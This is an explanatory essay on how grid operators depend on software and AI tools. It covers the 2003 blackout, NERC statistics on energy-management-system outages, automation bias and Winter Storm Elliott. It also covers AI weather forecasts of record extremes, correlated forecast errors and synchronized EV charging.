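Meanwhile, a major line had touched a tree and tripped at 15:05. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that until then the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of that line. Afterwards it was no longer N-1 secure, and nobody at FirstEnergy knew. Two more major lines then tripped on trees. By about 15:46 the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 to 2,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late. Just before 16:06 an overloaded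 line called Sammis-Star tripped, and the cascade spread beyond Ohio.

If FirstEnergy's operators had known that the alarms had failed, they might well have coped. The rest of the EMS was still collecting accurate data, which they could have scanned by hand, though new screens took up to 59 seconds to appear while both servers were down. The neighbouring utility American Electric Power phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it, and through the afternoon they discounted what callers told them, relying on their outdated picture of the grid. By the time they noticed the failure, they had used up nearly all the time they had. NERC's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found that they took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm program, although scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in that time.

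FirstEnergy also lost automatic generation control twice that afternoon, for about 15 minutes each time, and the investigators saw no sign that this affected the blackout. Losing a program that only informed people did more harm than losing one that directly controlled generators, so a tool's level of authority is a poor guide to how much the grid depends on it.

Software was only one of the causes, which the Task Force sorted into four groups. FirstEnergy had not properly studied how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to voltage collapse. Its operators did not realise that the grid was deteriorating. It had let trees grow too close to its lines. The organisations overseeing the wider grid gave FirstEnergy little effective help with diagnosis. NERC's investigators refused to accept "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and looked for the decisions behind the failure. FirstEnergy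 had no way to detect an alarm failure and no map board or similar display to fall back on, and it did not run contingency analysis regularly.

NERC judged that each cause on its own list was necessary for the blackout, which may be slightly too strong for the alarm failure. With working alarms, operators would have had about 40 minutes to act after the first line tripped, but they might not have used that time well. According to the Task Force's final report, FirstEnergy had not shown that it had an effective programme for manually cutting off customers.

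### Why most EMS failures do no damage

Control rooms have lost parts of their software hundreds of times since then without anything comparable happening. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 events in which a control centre lost an EMS function for at least half an hour. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none of the events led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or supply to customers. The state estimator or contingency analysis failed in 103 events, and SCADA, the telemetry and control network, failed in 77. Only two events involved automatic generation control.

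Later figures are similar. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 events in 2024, again with no such losses, although 27 involved a complete loss of monitoring or control. The average outage between 2020 and 2024 lasted 77 minutes. NERC puts availability over those years at 99.992%, or about 42 minutes of outage a year.

The causes are mostly mundane. A control centre lost contact with its own computers in another building because the licence for the connection had expired. A utility replaced a failed clock, configured the time signal wrongly, and lost all monitoring and control. State estimators have failed because a neighbour sent an impossible reading. NERC identified a root cause for 135 of the events from 2018 to 2020. It attributed 49% of these to management and organisation, such as poorly planned work, and 27% to design and engineering. The Midwest Reliability Organization,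 one of NERC's six regional partners, reported in its *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) that all four EMS events in its region in 2025 happened during or shortly after routine maintenance. Learned models need retraining as demand and equipment change, which would probably create more opportunities for this kind of mistake.

Grids survive these failures partly because governors and protection relays work without the control room, and power plants carry on at their last setting. Operators can often get information from a backup control centre, a neighbouring utility or the reliability coordinator. NERC also found that many companies kept state estimator support staff on site around the clock, and that they fixed many problems within half an hour. Luck plays a part too, because in most hours nothing on the grid needs a quick decision.

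There were no losses in the 262 events of 2018–2020 and 2024, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a rare disaster. When something has never happened in n trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is about 1.1% per event, assuming the events are alike and independent. At 42 events a year, a 1.1% risk would mean a loss about every two years. The true risk may be far lower, but this record alone isn't enough to show that.

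Reported events fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, but part of that fall may reflect a new reporting standard, which from April 2019 required companies to report only complete losses of monitoring or control. Reported failures of the state estimator or contingency analysis, which are partial losses, were 60% lower in 2020 than in 2018. Losses of SCADA rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020. NERC thinks better support explains some of the decline.

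These statistics cover tools that become unavailable better than tools that give wrong results unnoticed, because nobody reports an error they don't notice. NERC listed an undetectable error as a contributing cause 36 times, mainly because there was no alarm to warn staff of the failure. Those operators could have been making decisions from stale data, as FirstEnergy's did.

### Lost practice and too much trust

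An operator who can take over from a tool today may not be able to in five years. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't, but those people needed the routine work to stay in practice.

Experiments with AI assistants in grid control rooms have so far been few and small, so the better evidence comes from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid were more likely to miss it than students without. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it, and psychologists call both kinds of error automation bias.

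In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. Grid operators work in teams and usually have more time than pilots, so the comparison is rough. But running a grid without its software mostly means working out what is happening and deciding what to do next, which are closer to the skills the pilots had trouble with.

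FirstEnergy's operators showed that conventional software can lull people too, since they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well.

Automation bias may get worse as tools improve. Suppose an operator reviews 50 recommendations a day. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the operator encounters a mistake about every 20 days and has a reason to stay alert. If one in 100,000 is wrong, a mistake turns up every five or six years, and careful checking feels like a waste of time.

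The grid can still be safer overall with the better tool. An operator who catches 90% of the cruder tool's mistakes lets through one bad recommendation in 10,000, while an operator who catches only 10% of the better tool's mistakes lets through about one in 110,000. Automation bias would cancel out this improvement only if the remaining mistakes did much more damage than the old ones or came in clusters. That is plausible with machine learning, because a learned model is more likely to fail in conditions missing from its training data. An unprecedented heatwave could produce a whole afternoon of bad recommendations while operators are at their busiest.

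For this reason, many researchers want to keep people involved. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes work towards a grid that uses machine learning with human expertise in the loop. But people can serve as a fallback only if they get enough practice to do the job without the tool.

### Retired tools and staff

A utility can lose its fallback without deciding to give it up. In the first year of a new AI forecast, it might run its old forecasting program alongside and compare the two. By the third year, the AI forecast has nearly always been better, and nobody retrains the old program. By the fifth year, several data centres have changed the pattern of demand, the old program is badly wrong, and the engineer who understood it has retired. The utility now depends on the AI forecast because it has no working alternative, even though the AI forecast itself has not changed.

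There seems to be no well-documented case yet of AI causing a grid operator to lose its fallback in this way, but some of the conditions for it exist. In its 2025 report, NERC repeated an earlier warning that the industry would struggle to keep enough skilled workers as experienced staff leave. Utilities also don't always understand the software they already have. In 68 of the 203 EMS events from 2018–2020 that NERC had finished processing, the analysis found no root cause. One common reason was that a vendor's patch had fixed the fault without the utility learning what was wrong.

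A documented fallback can also work badly in practice. During the pandemic in 2020, many companies split their shifts between the main and backup control centres to keep staff apart. NERC found that inadequate plans for working this way delayed their response to software failures, and it recommended better materials and tools for the backup centres. It also wants companies to run drills for losing the energy management system, because written procedures are not enough.

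Utilities can also use software instead of building new lines and transformers, as PG&E hopes to do, and this is much harder to undo. A company that stops trusting a forecasting program can reinstall the old one within days or weeks, but building a power line it had skipped takes years.

### Running closer to the limits

A more accurate tool can save money by letting operators reduce safety margins. Suppose the three parallel lines from earlier have a joint secure limit of 200 MW, and the operator's estimate of the flow may be up to 5% too low. A careful operator would schedule 190 MW. If an AI tool reduces the possible error to 1%, scheduling 198 MW is just as safe. Power from the distant generators costs $40 per megawatt-hour less than power from the city plant, so the extra 8 MW saves $320 an hour, or about $2.8 million over a full year.

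This is a real gain, and it doesn't reduce security while the tool works. If the tool fails, the operator has to go back to 190 MW and generate the other 8 MW in the city, which is easy if the city plant is still running. But the plant earns less now that the lines carry more. If it closes, the operator has nothing to replace the 8 MW with, and the grid depends on the tool to keep the lines secure.

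Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman have studied what happens when margins shrink like this across a whole grid over many years. With Poole, they analysed 15 years of North American blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). They found that large blackouts were much more common than one would expect if sizes followed a bell curve or an exponential distribution. The tail of the distribution looked more like a power law, in which the probability of a blackout larger than s is

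P(S > s) ∝ s⁻ᵃ

If the exponent a is 1, for example, blackouts above 10,000 MW are only ten times rarer than those above 1,000 MW. If blackout sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 MW, the larger blackouts would be about 8,000 times rarer. Under a power law like this, rare large blackouts make up a considerable share of the total risk.

Their explanation is that grids drift towards a critical point, where large cascades become likely. The group tested this with a computer model. Each simulated day, a dispatch program sets the generators, a few lines fail at random, and overloaded lines may fail too. The program then adjusts the generators and cuts off customers where it has to, and the process repeats until the cascade stops. Over simulated years, slowly growing demand uses up the grid's spare capacity until blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen the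 lines involved. The grid therefore settles close to the critical point without anyone choosing to run it there. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), Dobson, Carreras and colleagues warned that some ways of preventing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely, because fewer small blackouts can mean fewer upgrades.

An AI optimiser lets existing lines carry more power, so the utility can put off building new ones. Fewer small overloads occur, and demand grows to use the extra capacity. If the theory is right, the grid could have fewer blackouts but about the same or a higher risk of a very large one, and it would need the optimiser to keep working.

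There are good reasons to doubt that it would happen so neatly. The historical data are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, since other processes, such as the enormous variation in the size of storms, can also produce power laws. The model simplifies the physics of the grid and leaves out control-room mistakes, which were central to the 2003 blackout. Operators also have to obey the N-1 rule however good their software is, so they can use an optimiser to use up the spare margin above the secure limit but can't lawfully plan to go past that limit. A regulator could also require a wider margin, which an optimiser would treat as another constraint.

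The 2003 blackout only partly supports the theory. The grid was N-1 secure until 15:05, and the Task Force ruled out high flows across the region as a direct cause. But NERC found that in 1999 FirstEnergy had lowered the minimum voltages it allowed in the Cleveland-Akron area below the limits used by the grid's previous operators. That change reduced a margin, but FirstEnergy made it without an optimiser.

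More recent figures don't show that optimisation has made large blackouts more likely, though a few years of data could hardly reveal a change in such rare events. Some margins are shrinking for reasons other than optimisation. Utility Dive reports NERC's finding that the forced outage rate of power plants, which had rarely been above 8%, rose to 9.2% in 2025, mainly because of breakdowns at coal and combined-cycle gas units. This left operators with less reserve to deploy. An optimiser introduced now may come to look essential partly because old power plants are breaking down.

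### The risk of refusing better tools

Grid operators can't avoid these risks by staying as they are, because the grid itself is changing. According to MRO, growth in renewables is making output more variable on the Southwest Power Pool's grid in the central United States, so other plants have to adjust their output more steeply. New data centres and factories are also making demand there less certain.

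Faster changes in supply and demand weaken the manual fallback whether or not an operator uses AI. In the earlier dispatch example, 500 MW of spare capacity lasted ten minutes while demand rose by 50 MW a minute. If solar output falls at sunset while demand rises, the gap between demand and supply might grow by 150 MW a minute, and the same capacity would last a little over three minutes. Operators who could phone power plants in ten minutes may not manage it in three. If they can't, the grid already depends on its conventional dispatch program, even without AI.

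This is the main argument for AI in operators' own papers. ERCOT expects machine learning to help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy after the October 2023 executive order on AI, likewise focuses on how AI could support reliability while the grid changes rapidly. Neither organisation reports a measured fall in blackouts.

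There is some evidence that better tools in general reduce risk. In late 2018 one organisation in the eastern part of the North American grid found that its operators could not always tell when an overload broke a critical operating limit. It upgraded its software to identify and track these breaches automatically. Reported breaches lasting more than ten minutes on the Eastern and Québec grids reached a record 38 in 2019, presumably because the new software revealed cases that people had been missing. By 2024 the number had fallen to one, and NERC says the organisation's work was a major reason. NERC doesn't describe the software as AI, but without it the operators had been running more risk than they knew.

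The investigators of the 2003 blackout also thought FirstEnergy had too few working tools. Regular contingency analysis would have alerted its operators once the first line tripped. The Task Force made 46 recommendations, including better real-time tools for operators, and did not recommend going back to running the grid by hand.

A rough calculation helps to compare the risks of adopting a tool and refusing it. Let R be the risk of a blackout in an average hour without the tool. Suppose the tool halves that risk while it works, and fails for a fraction q of the time, during which the risk is k times R. Adopting the tool reduces the total risk as long as

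(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × k < 1

If the tool is as reliable as NERC says EMSs are, q is 0.00008, and k would have to exceed about 6,000 to cancel out the benefit. If the tool is silently wrong 1% of the time, that threshold falls to about 50. With these numbers, even a tool the grid can't do without may be worth having, and a good fallback makes it safer by lowering k.

The value of k is the hardest to know, and it depends on when the tool fails. FirstEnergy lost its alarms on a hot afternoon when demand was high and three of the area's generating units were already out of service. An hour without alarms on a mild spring night would have mattered much less. An AI forecast that goes wrong mainly in extreme weather would fail when reserves are lowest, so its average error is a poor measure of the danger.

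## Can a wrong forecast or dispatch decision cause a blackout?

A bad forecast can leave customers without power, but several other things have to go wrong first. Suppose an operator forecasts a peak of 30,000 MW for tomorrow morning and commits plants that can supply 32,000 MW. Demand then reaches 33,000 MW. The operator uses up the 2,000 MW of reserve and is still 1,000 MW short.

Emergency measures come next. Quick-starting plants might add 300 MW, and operators of neighbouring grids might sell another 400 MW. Customers who are paid to cut their use when asked might save 200 MW. Lowering the voltage slightly on local networks, which makes many appliances draw less power, might save the last 100 MW. Most people would not notice any of this.

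If neighbouring grids have no power to sell, the operator is 400 MW short and has to cut off that much demand on purpose, which engineers call load shedding. Utilities try to rotate the outages so that each neighbourhood loses power for perhaps half an hour at a time. Operators usually start shedding before reserves run out, so that they can still cover the failure of another power station.

An uncontrolled collapse becomes likely only if operators shed too little load or shed it too late, and the under-frequency relays then fail to restore the balance. Restoring power after an uncontrolled cascade can take days, as it did in 2003, whereas operators can quickly reconnect the customers they choose to disconnect in a rotating outage.

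Controlled outages can still kill people. In February 2021 Texas operators cut off 20,000 MW during a freeze. According to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), some Texans had no power for up to four days, and estimates of the deaths range from over 200 to over 800. (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US bulk power system.)

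A wrong dispatch decision can lead to a blackout without most of these steps. Supply may match demand exactly, with normal frequency and plenty of reserve, while the plan is not N-1 secure. Nobody declares an emergency, because there is no shortage. This can cause a blackout only if the contingency analysis misses the problem and a line fails before anyone corrects it, but the overloads can then spread within minutes. Operators usually have hours of warning before a shortage but may have none when the dispatch is insecure. Some blackouts involve neither a shortage nor an insecure dispatch, such as the Iberian blackout of April 2025, in which voltage rose out of control.

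### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott brought severe cold to most of the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. The National Weather Service had warned of the cold on 14 December, but FERC and NERC found that most of the grid operators in the worst-hit area significantly underestimated demand for 23 and 24 December. Many of these operators normally aim to keep their forecast error near or below 3%.

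PJM forecast a peak of about 127,000 MW for 23 December, but demand reached about 136,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. For the next day it forecast 121,723 MW, and demand reached 131,113 MW. PJM officials told Utility Dive soon afterwards that their models had been about 10% too low, but the error calculated from these figures is roughly 7%.

Power station failures were a much bigger problem. By 8 a.m. on 24 December, breakdowns, frozen equipment and fuel shortages had taken out about 46,000 MW of PJM's generation. That was 24% of its fleet and nearly five times the forecast error. PJM had also expected customers in its emergency programmes to cut their use by about 7,400 MW that morning, but they cut it by about 2,400 MW.

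PJM still avoided load shedding, largely because it normally sells power to its neighbours and could stop. In the hour before 8 a.m. it held back more than 9,000 MW of exports, about the size of its forecast error. Some of that power had been meant for utilities that were already cutting off customers. A forecasting error in one area can therefore contribute to outages in another even if no line is overloaded.

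Duke Energy, whose two Carolina utilities serve over 2.7 million customers, was one of the buyers. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023) lists five causes of Duke's outages, beginning with load forecasting and supply planning. On the morning of 23 December, Duke forecast a peak of 33,273 MW for the next morning. The report estimates that demand would have reached 36,543 MW if Duke had not cut off any customers. The forecast error alone, 3,270 MW, was more than the 2,600 MW of reserves that Duke expected to have.

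Duke also lost about 2,000 MW of generation overnight and up to 940 MW of purchased power, mostly from PJM. These losses and the forecast error add up to roughly 6,200 MW, and the forecast error makes up about half of that. This share is only a rough measure of the forecast's role. A correct forecast would not have lowered demand, but it would have given Duke more time to find supply.

It is unclear how much more supply Duke could have found. Two of its older steam units, totalling 426 MW, were in long-term reserve and needed five days' notice plus more than a day to start. Most of its neighbours were also short of power. But the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff faults Duke's response to warning signs as well as its forecasting model. Duke's planning had shown its spare supply shrinking since 21 December, and Duke did not respond adequately. On 22 December, its meteorologists warned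 that the models would underestimate the effect of wind combined with cold. On 23 December, Duke failed to update its forecast for the next day, although demand at one of its two utilities was increasingly exceeding the forecast.

A second software failure made the outages longer. Duke had a program to rotate them automatically, switching each circuit off for 15 to 30 minutes before moving on to the next. At Duke Energy Progress, the program stopped responding during an attempt to reconnect customers, seven minutes after staff first used it. At Duke Energy Carolinas, it shed 1,000 MW, then failed when operators tried to shed another 300 MW. Staff had to restore power by hand. Duke had been telling customers to expect outages of 30 to 60 minutes, but the 94,893 customers it cut off in South Carolina were without power for just under three hours on average, and some for over ten.

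The investigators traced this failure to a software update that caused problems between the program and other Duke software. Duke had tested the program only in simulation and with smaller amounts of load, because a live test would have cut off real customers. The program followed a fixed rotation, so it was conventional automation rather than AI. It did not cause the shortage, and the manual fallback protected the grid, but the fallback was slow and left customers without power for longer. In January 2026 Duke said it had made many improvements since the storm but would keep rotating outages as a last resort, according to Axios' *How Duke Energy plans to keep outages from happening* (2026).

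Forecasting mattered less in Kentucky, where two companies, LG&E and KU, deliberately cut off customers because of an energy emergency for the first time. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributes these rolling blackouts to unavailable generation, curtailed imports and the withdrawal of reserves that several utilities had agreed to share. The last two causes came from shortages on neighbouring grids, as at Duke.

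Utilities in the Southeast shed a total of more than 5,400 MW at different times, the largest controlled load shedding ever recorded on the eastern grid. The grid's frequency fell to 59.936 hertz early on 24 December. No cascade followed, but investigators from FERC and NERC were concerned that one more large failure could have made the whole grid unstable.

The forecasts used machine learning, at least in the broad sense. According to PJM's review of the storm, its load-forecasting models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and the cold on these days was outside the range of that data. Duke's models also relied on past hourly demand, along with weather forecasts and the calendar. Those descriptions would fit a simple regression as well as a neural network, so Elliott is good evidence about models that learn from past data, but not about modern AI in particular.

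### California, August 2020

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered rotating outages on 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States. CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis*, written with two state agencies, found no single root cause. Demand exceeded the level that the state's planning targets allowed for. CAISO (2020) also listed the sudden loss of several large gas-fired units, large exports, and a weather-related fault that cut transmission capacity from the Pacific Northwest by about 650 MW. The Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication, puts the gas outages at 1,400 to 2,000 MW.

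Market software contributed because its day-ahead results obscured the shortage. In CAISO's day-ahead market, electricity retailers say how much power they will need, and a program matches their demand with offers of supply. That August, the retailers scheduled too little power. Traders could also make "convergence bids", financial bets on the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices. These look like supply or demand in the day-ahead market, but no power station has to back them.

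A further step, called residual unit commitment, is supposed to catch such gaps. Suppose CAISO expects demand of 45,000 MW but retailers have scheduled only 42,000. The market clears at 42,000, and the remaining 3,000 MW of generation looks spare, so some of it may be sold for export. The commitment step should compare the physical supply with the 45,000 MW forecast and reserve enough plants to cover the difference. An earlier change had inadvertently stopped this step from detecting the retailers' under-scheduling and the effect of the financial bids. According to Greentech Media's *Report cites planning, market failures at root of California's rolling blackouts*, the analysis also found that convergence bidding had led to an overestimate of the available imports.

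The software's share of the blame would be hard to quantify. The heat and the gas plant outages would have happened anyway, but a correct program would have revealed the shortage a day earlier, when CAISO could still have limited exports or committed more supply. The three agencies published their final analysis in January 2021, according to the CPUC (2021), the state's utility regulator.

This was a conventional optimiser following rules that people had written, and the fault was in the rules. Some retailers may have used machine learning to estimate their own demand, but the official analysis doesn't list that as a factor. The program could do damage without much intelligence because it was the check on other people's forecasts, and operators had no reason to distrust it until the supply ran out.

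### Why AI errors may cluster in extreme conditions

Extreme days are scarce in training data. PJM's three years of training data contained only three Christmases, two of them during the pandemic. Holidays normally reduce demand and severe cold raises it, but the data included no holiday with cold like Winter Storm Elliott's.

How a model errs outside the range of its training data depends partly on its type. The decision trees described earlier end in fixed demand figures, so a tree trained only on temperatures of −10 degrees and above predicts the same demand at −15 as at −10. If each further degree of cold adds 1,500 MW, its forecast at −15 is 7,500 MW too low. Gradient boosting has the same limitation. A linear regression continues its slope, which is safer here, but its forecast may still be too low because many heat pumps switch on electric backup heaters in severe cold, making demand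 rise faster than in milder weather.

Training on older data would add more cold snaps, but it would also teach the model how people used electricity ten years ago. Since then, households have switched from gas to electric heating, installed solar panels and bought electric cars, and data centres have changed the pattern of demand in some areas. Engineers can give recent data more weight or add simulated extremes, but the accuracy of the simulated days depends on the assumptions used to create them.

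Errors also cluster because forecasters use the same information. Several utilities may buy temperature forecasts from the same weather service and use similar software to predict demand from them. If the weather service expects a cold front six hours too late, the utilities will all predict the rise in demand too late. The same cold can freeze the power stations they had counted on for reserve power, as happened during Winter Storm Elliott.

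In 2024, before most grid operators used much AI, the US Department of Energy sorted the risks of AI in energy infrastructure into four categories: unintentional failures, attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and compromised supply chains. Unintentional failures can happen when training data are skewed, when a model has to extrapolate beyond them, or when it optimises for a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended. PJM's forecast for Elliott is a fairly good example of a model extrapolating beyond its training data.

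Human forecasters are not clearly better than the models. Duke's meteorologists were right about its models in December 2022, but that is one case, and people have as few extreme days to learn from as the models do.

### AI weather models and record-breaking events

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on record-breaking weather. It counted a record whenever the weather at a point on the map was more extreme than anything seen there in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can produce many records at neighbouring points.

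On average, the AI models mostly beat the European weather centre's physics-based model, but they did worse on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. They tended to underestimate the heat, cold or wind, and their errors grew the further the weather went beyond the old record. The models also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. A grid operator who averaged all three AI forecasts for safety would therefore have gained less than expected.

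Researchers have since challenged how far these results apply. The AI models in the study each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39, even though neither outcome is 39. If the old record is 40, the model will never forecast a new record in this situation, even if it has learned the correct probabilities. A physics-based model that simulates one possible future will sometimes give 42, which would be a record.

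A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI ensembles, the figure was 9 to 21%, depending on the model and how far ahead it forecast. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9 and 16%, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

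Those figures come from comparing the forecasts with a gridded estimate of the weather. When Wessel and colleagues used weather station readings instead, 50 to 52% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles did better, but an operator who planned for their hottest forecast would still have underestimated about half of the local records.

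Raw forecasts may also understate the predictive skill of the single-forecast models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to each model before comparing them, and GraphCast then beat the physics-based model for every kind of record in the study. But the recalibration uses the same events it is scored on, so the result is an upper estimate of what a forecaster could achieve in practice.

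Cold and wind matter to grids as much as heat. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one at forecasting records of all three in *Beyond the record*. For cold records two days ahead, all four AI ensembles did 34 to 41% better on a score that counts missed records and false alarms. At ten days, their advantage shrank to between 9 and 17%. For wind records two days ahead, three were 16 to 19% better, and the fourth, a deliberately lightweight model, was 29% worse.

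A forecasting model can score better without giving better warning of extreme weather. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of one model's improvement came from raising fewer false alarms when no record fell. When records did fall, it was hardly better than the physics-based ensemble. Fewer false alarms save a grid operator from paying for unnecessary reserve, but they don't help on the day of the heatwave. For the most extreme cold, however, the AI ensembles were clearly better when records fell.

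These newer studies make it hard to argue that AI weather models generally fail beyond their training data. But both ensemble studies cover only 2022 and include few of the most extreme events. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases of heat that beat the old record by more than two standard deviations, and some of those were probably from the same heatwave. Their rankings also changed depending on which dataset they treated as the truth. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models had forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but had done worse than the physics-based model on the Pacific Northwest heatwave that summer. The same team told Physics World that it is now also testing probabilistic models.

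Better weather forecasts would have helped only modestly during Winter Storm Elliott. Duke's final temperature forecasts were only slightly too warm, but its demand forecasts were thousands of megawatts too low. The larger error came from converting weather into demand. A better weather model, even one trained on decades of global data, doesn't fix a demand model trained on three local winters.

### When several forecasts are wrong together

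The danger of shared errors is easiest to see by adding them up. Suppose a grid has four zones, and the demand forecast for each has a standard error of 500 MW, which means that it is usually within about 500 MW of the truth. For n zones, each with standard error σ, and with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard error of the total is

σ_total = σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

If the errors are independent, the correlation ρ is 0 and the total is 500 × √4 = 1,000 MW. This is half the sum of the four errors, because a forecast that is too low in one zone is often offset by one that is too high in another. If ρ is 0.5, the total rises to 500 × √10, or 1,581 MW. If the errors are identical, ρ is 1, none of the error cancels, and the total is 2,000 MW.

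An operator who assumes the zones' errors are independent might hold reserves of twice the standard error, or 2,000 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, demand would then exceed the forecast by more than the reserves about 2.3% of the time, or once in 44 peaks. If the zones' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same reserves would fall short 10% of the time, and if the errors were identical, 16% of the time, or about once in six peaks. An operator who checked each zone's forecast separately would miss the problem, because each forecast is as accurate as it would be if the errors were independent.

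Past data may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the errors are independent on 350 days of the year and identical on the 15 days with the worst storms. Over the whole year, the standard error of the total is about 1,060 MW, close enough to the 1,000 MW for fully independent errors that independence seems a reasonable assumption. On the 15 stormy days, it is 2,000 MW. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that each zone's forecast is as accurate in a storm as on a mild day. It also leaves out power stations that fail in the same cold and any automated devices that respond to the same signal at the same moment.

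To have the same protection on those 15 days, the operator would need 4,000 MW of reserve. Holding that much all year would be wasteful, so it makes more sense to increase reserves when a storm is coming. An AI tool like the reserve forecast that ERCOT has considered could help by estimating how uncertain tomorrow's demand forecast is. But if the tool uses the same weather forecast as the four demand models, it may underestimate the storm too, and recommend too little reserve on the day all four are wrong.

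## Can thousands of automated devices go wrong together?

A home car charger typically draws 7 kilowatts, so one starting at the wrong time doesn't affect a national grid. A million of them can draw 7 gigawatts (GW), or 7,000 MW, as much as several large power stations produce. Grids have long benefited from customers acting independently, because total demand changes smoothly when kettles and washing machines start at different moments. Software can remove that independence by making many devices act at once for the same reason.

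### How a charging service works

A charging service is a virtual power plant made of cars. Suppose a driver plugs in at 6 p.m. and tells an app that the car needs 21 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m. The service combines this request with the price of electricity in each half hour of the night and any instruction from the grid operator. At 7 kilowatts the car needs three hours, so the software picks the six cheapest half hours and sends the schedule to the charger. The charger switches the current on and off, and measures and reports how much electricity the car has drawn. If the car has charged more slowly than expected, the service adds another half hour.

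If 100,000 drivers face the same prices and have similar deadlines, their cars will charge in nearly the same six half-hour slots. Each schedule may be the best one for its owner. Better AI could bunch the cars more tightly, because cruder programs would make different mistakes, which would tend to spread the charging out.

The grid operator also sees the result late. *Operational Metering Requirements* (Akoury and Scheper, 2025), a study for a programme that brings household devices into Britain's electricity markets, assumes that a fleet of chargers can reach full power within 30 seconds and stop within three. Suppose a 700 MW fleet starts over 30 seconds and each charger reports every ten. The average reading is then five seconds old, in which time the fleet adds about 117 MW, so the operator's figure is too low by that amount. If the fleet stopped within three seconds, all 700 MW would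 be gone before most chargers had reported the change.

### A million chargers

If 100,000 chargers start in the same minute, demand jumps by 700 MW. According to EDF Energy, Britain's grid operator held 1,400 MW in reserve in September 2025 to cover the largest credible sudden loss, which was the failure of an undersea cable called the Viking Link. The jump would use half of that reserve. The grid should survive it, but would have much less protection if a large power station failed in the next few minutes. If 200,000 chargers started together, they would use the whole reserve.

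Spreading the same 100,000 starts over ten minutes reduces the ramp to 70 MW a minute, which ordinary dispatch can follow much more easily. The chargers can do this without a coordinator if each sets its own random delay between 0 and 600 seconds. An average of 10,000 chargers then start each minute, and the number typically varies by about 95, or less than 1 MW.

However, a delay spreads demand out without reducing it. If all million chargers respond to the start of a cheap tariff, demand still rises by 700 MW a minute for ten minutes with a ten-minute delay. A thirty-minute delay would cut this to 233 MW a minute.

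Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for Britain's grid operator, used forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in Britain by 2035. If just 2% of their chargers switched on together, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW. Sygensys identified the risks in brainstorming sessions with industry experts, so the report is better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would. The company also had a commercial interest in the problem, because it was developing products to make charging more resilient.

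Sygensys also pointed out that chargers can weaken the grid's emergency defences. A typical charger keeps its power constant, so lowering the voltage doesn't reduce its demand. Some cars can also send power back to the grid. If an under-frequency relay disconnects a neighbourhood where cars are doing this, the grid loses their supply along with the neighbourhood's demand, so the relay helps less than its designers intended.

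### Britain's random delay

Since 30 June 2022, new private electric vehicle chargers in Britain have had to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, before they start charging or change their rate. The requirement is in regulation 11 of the *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, and the UK government's *Electric vehicle smart charging* page confirms the date. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely.

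The owner can cancel the delay. The rule also exempts chargers when something else has already applied an equivalent delay, or when they are providing "response" services, such as helping to correct the grid's frequency, because a ten-minute wait would make those services useless.

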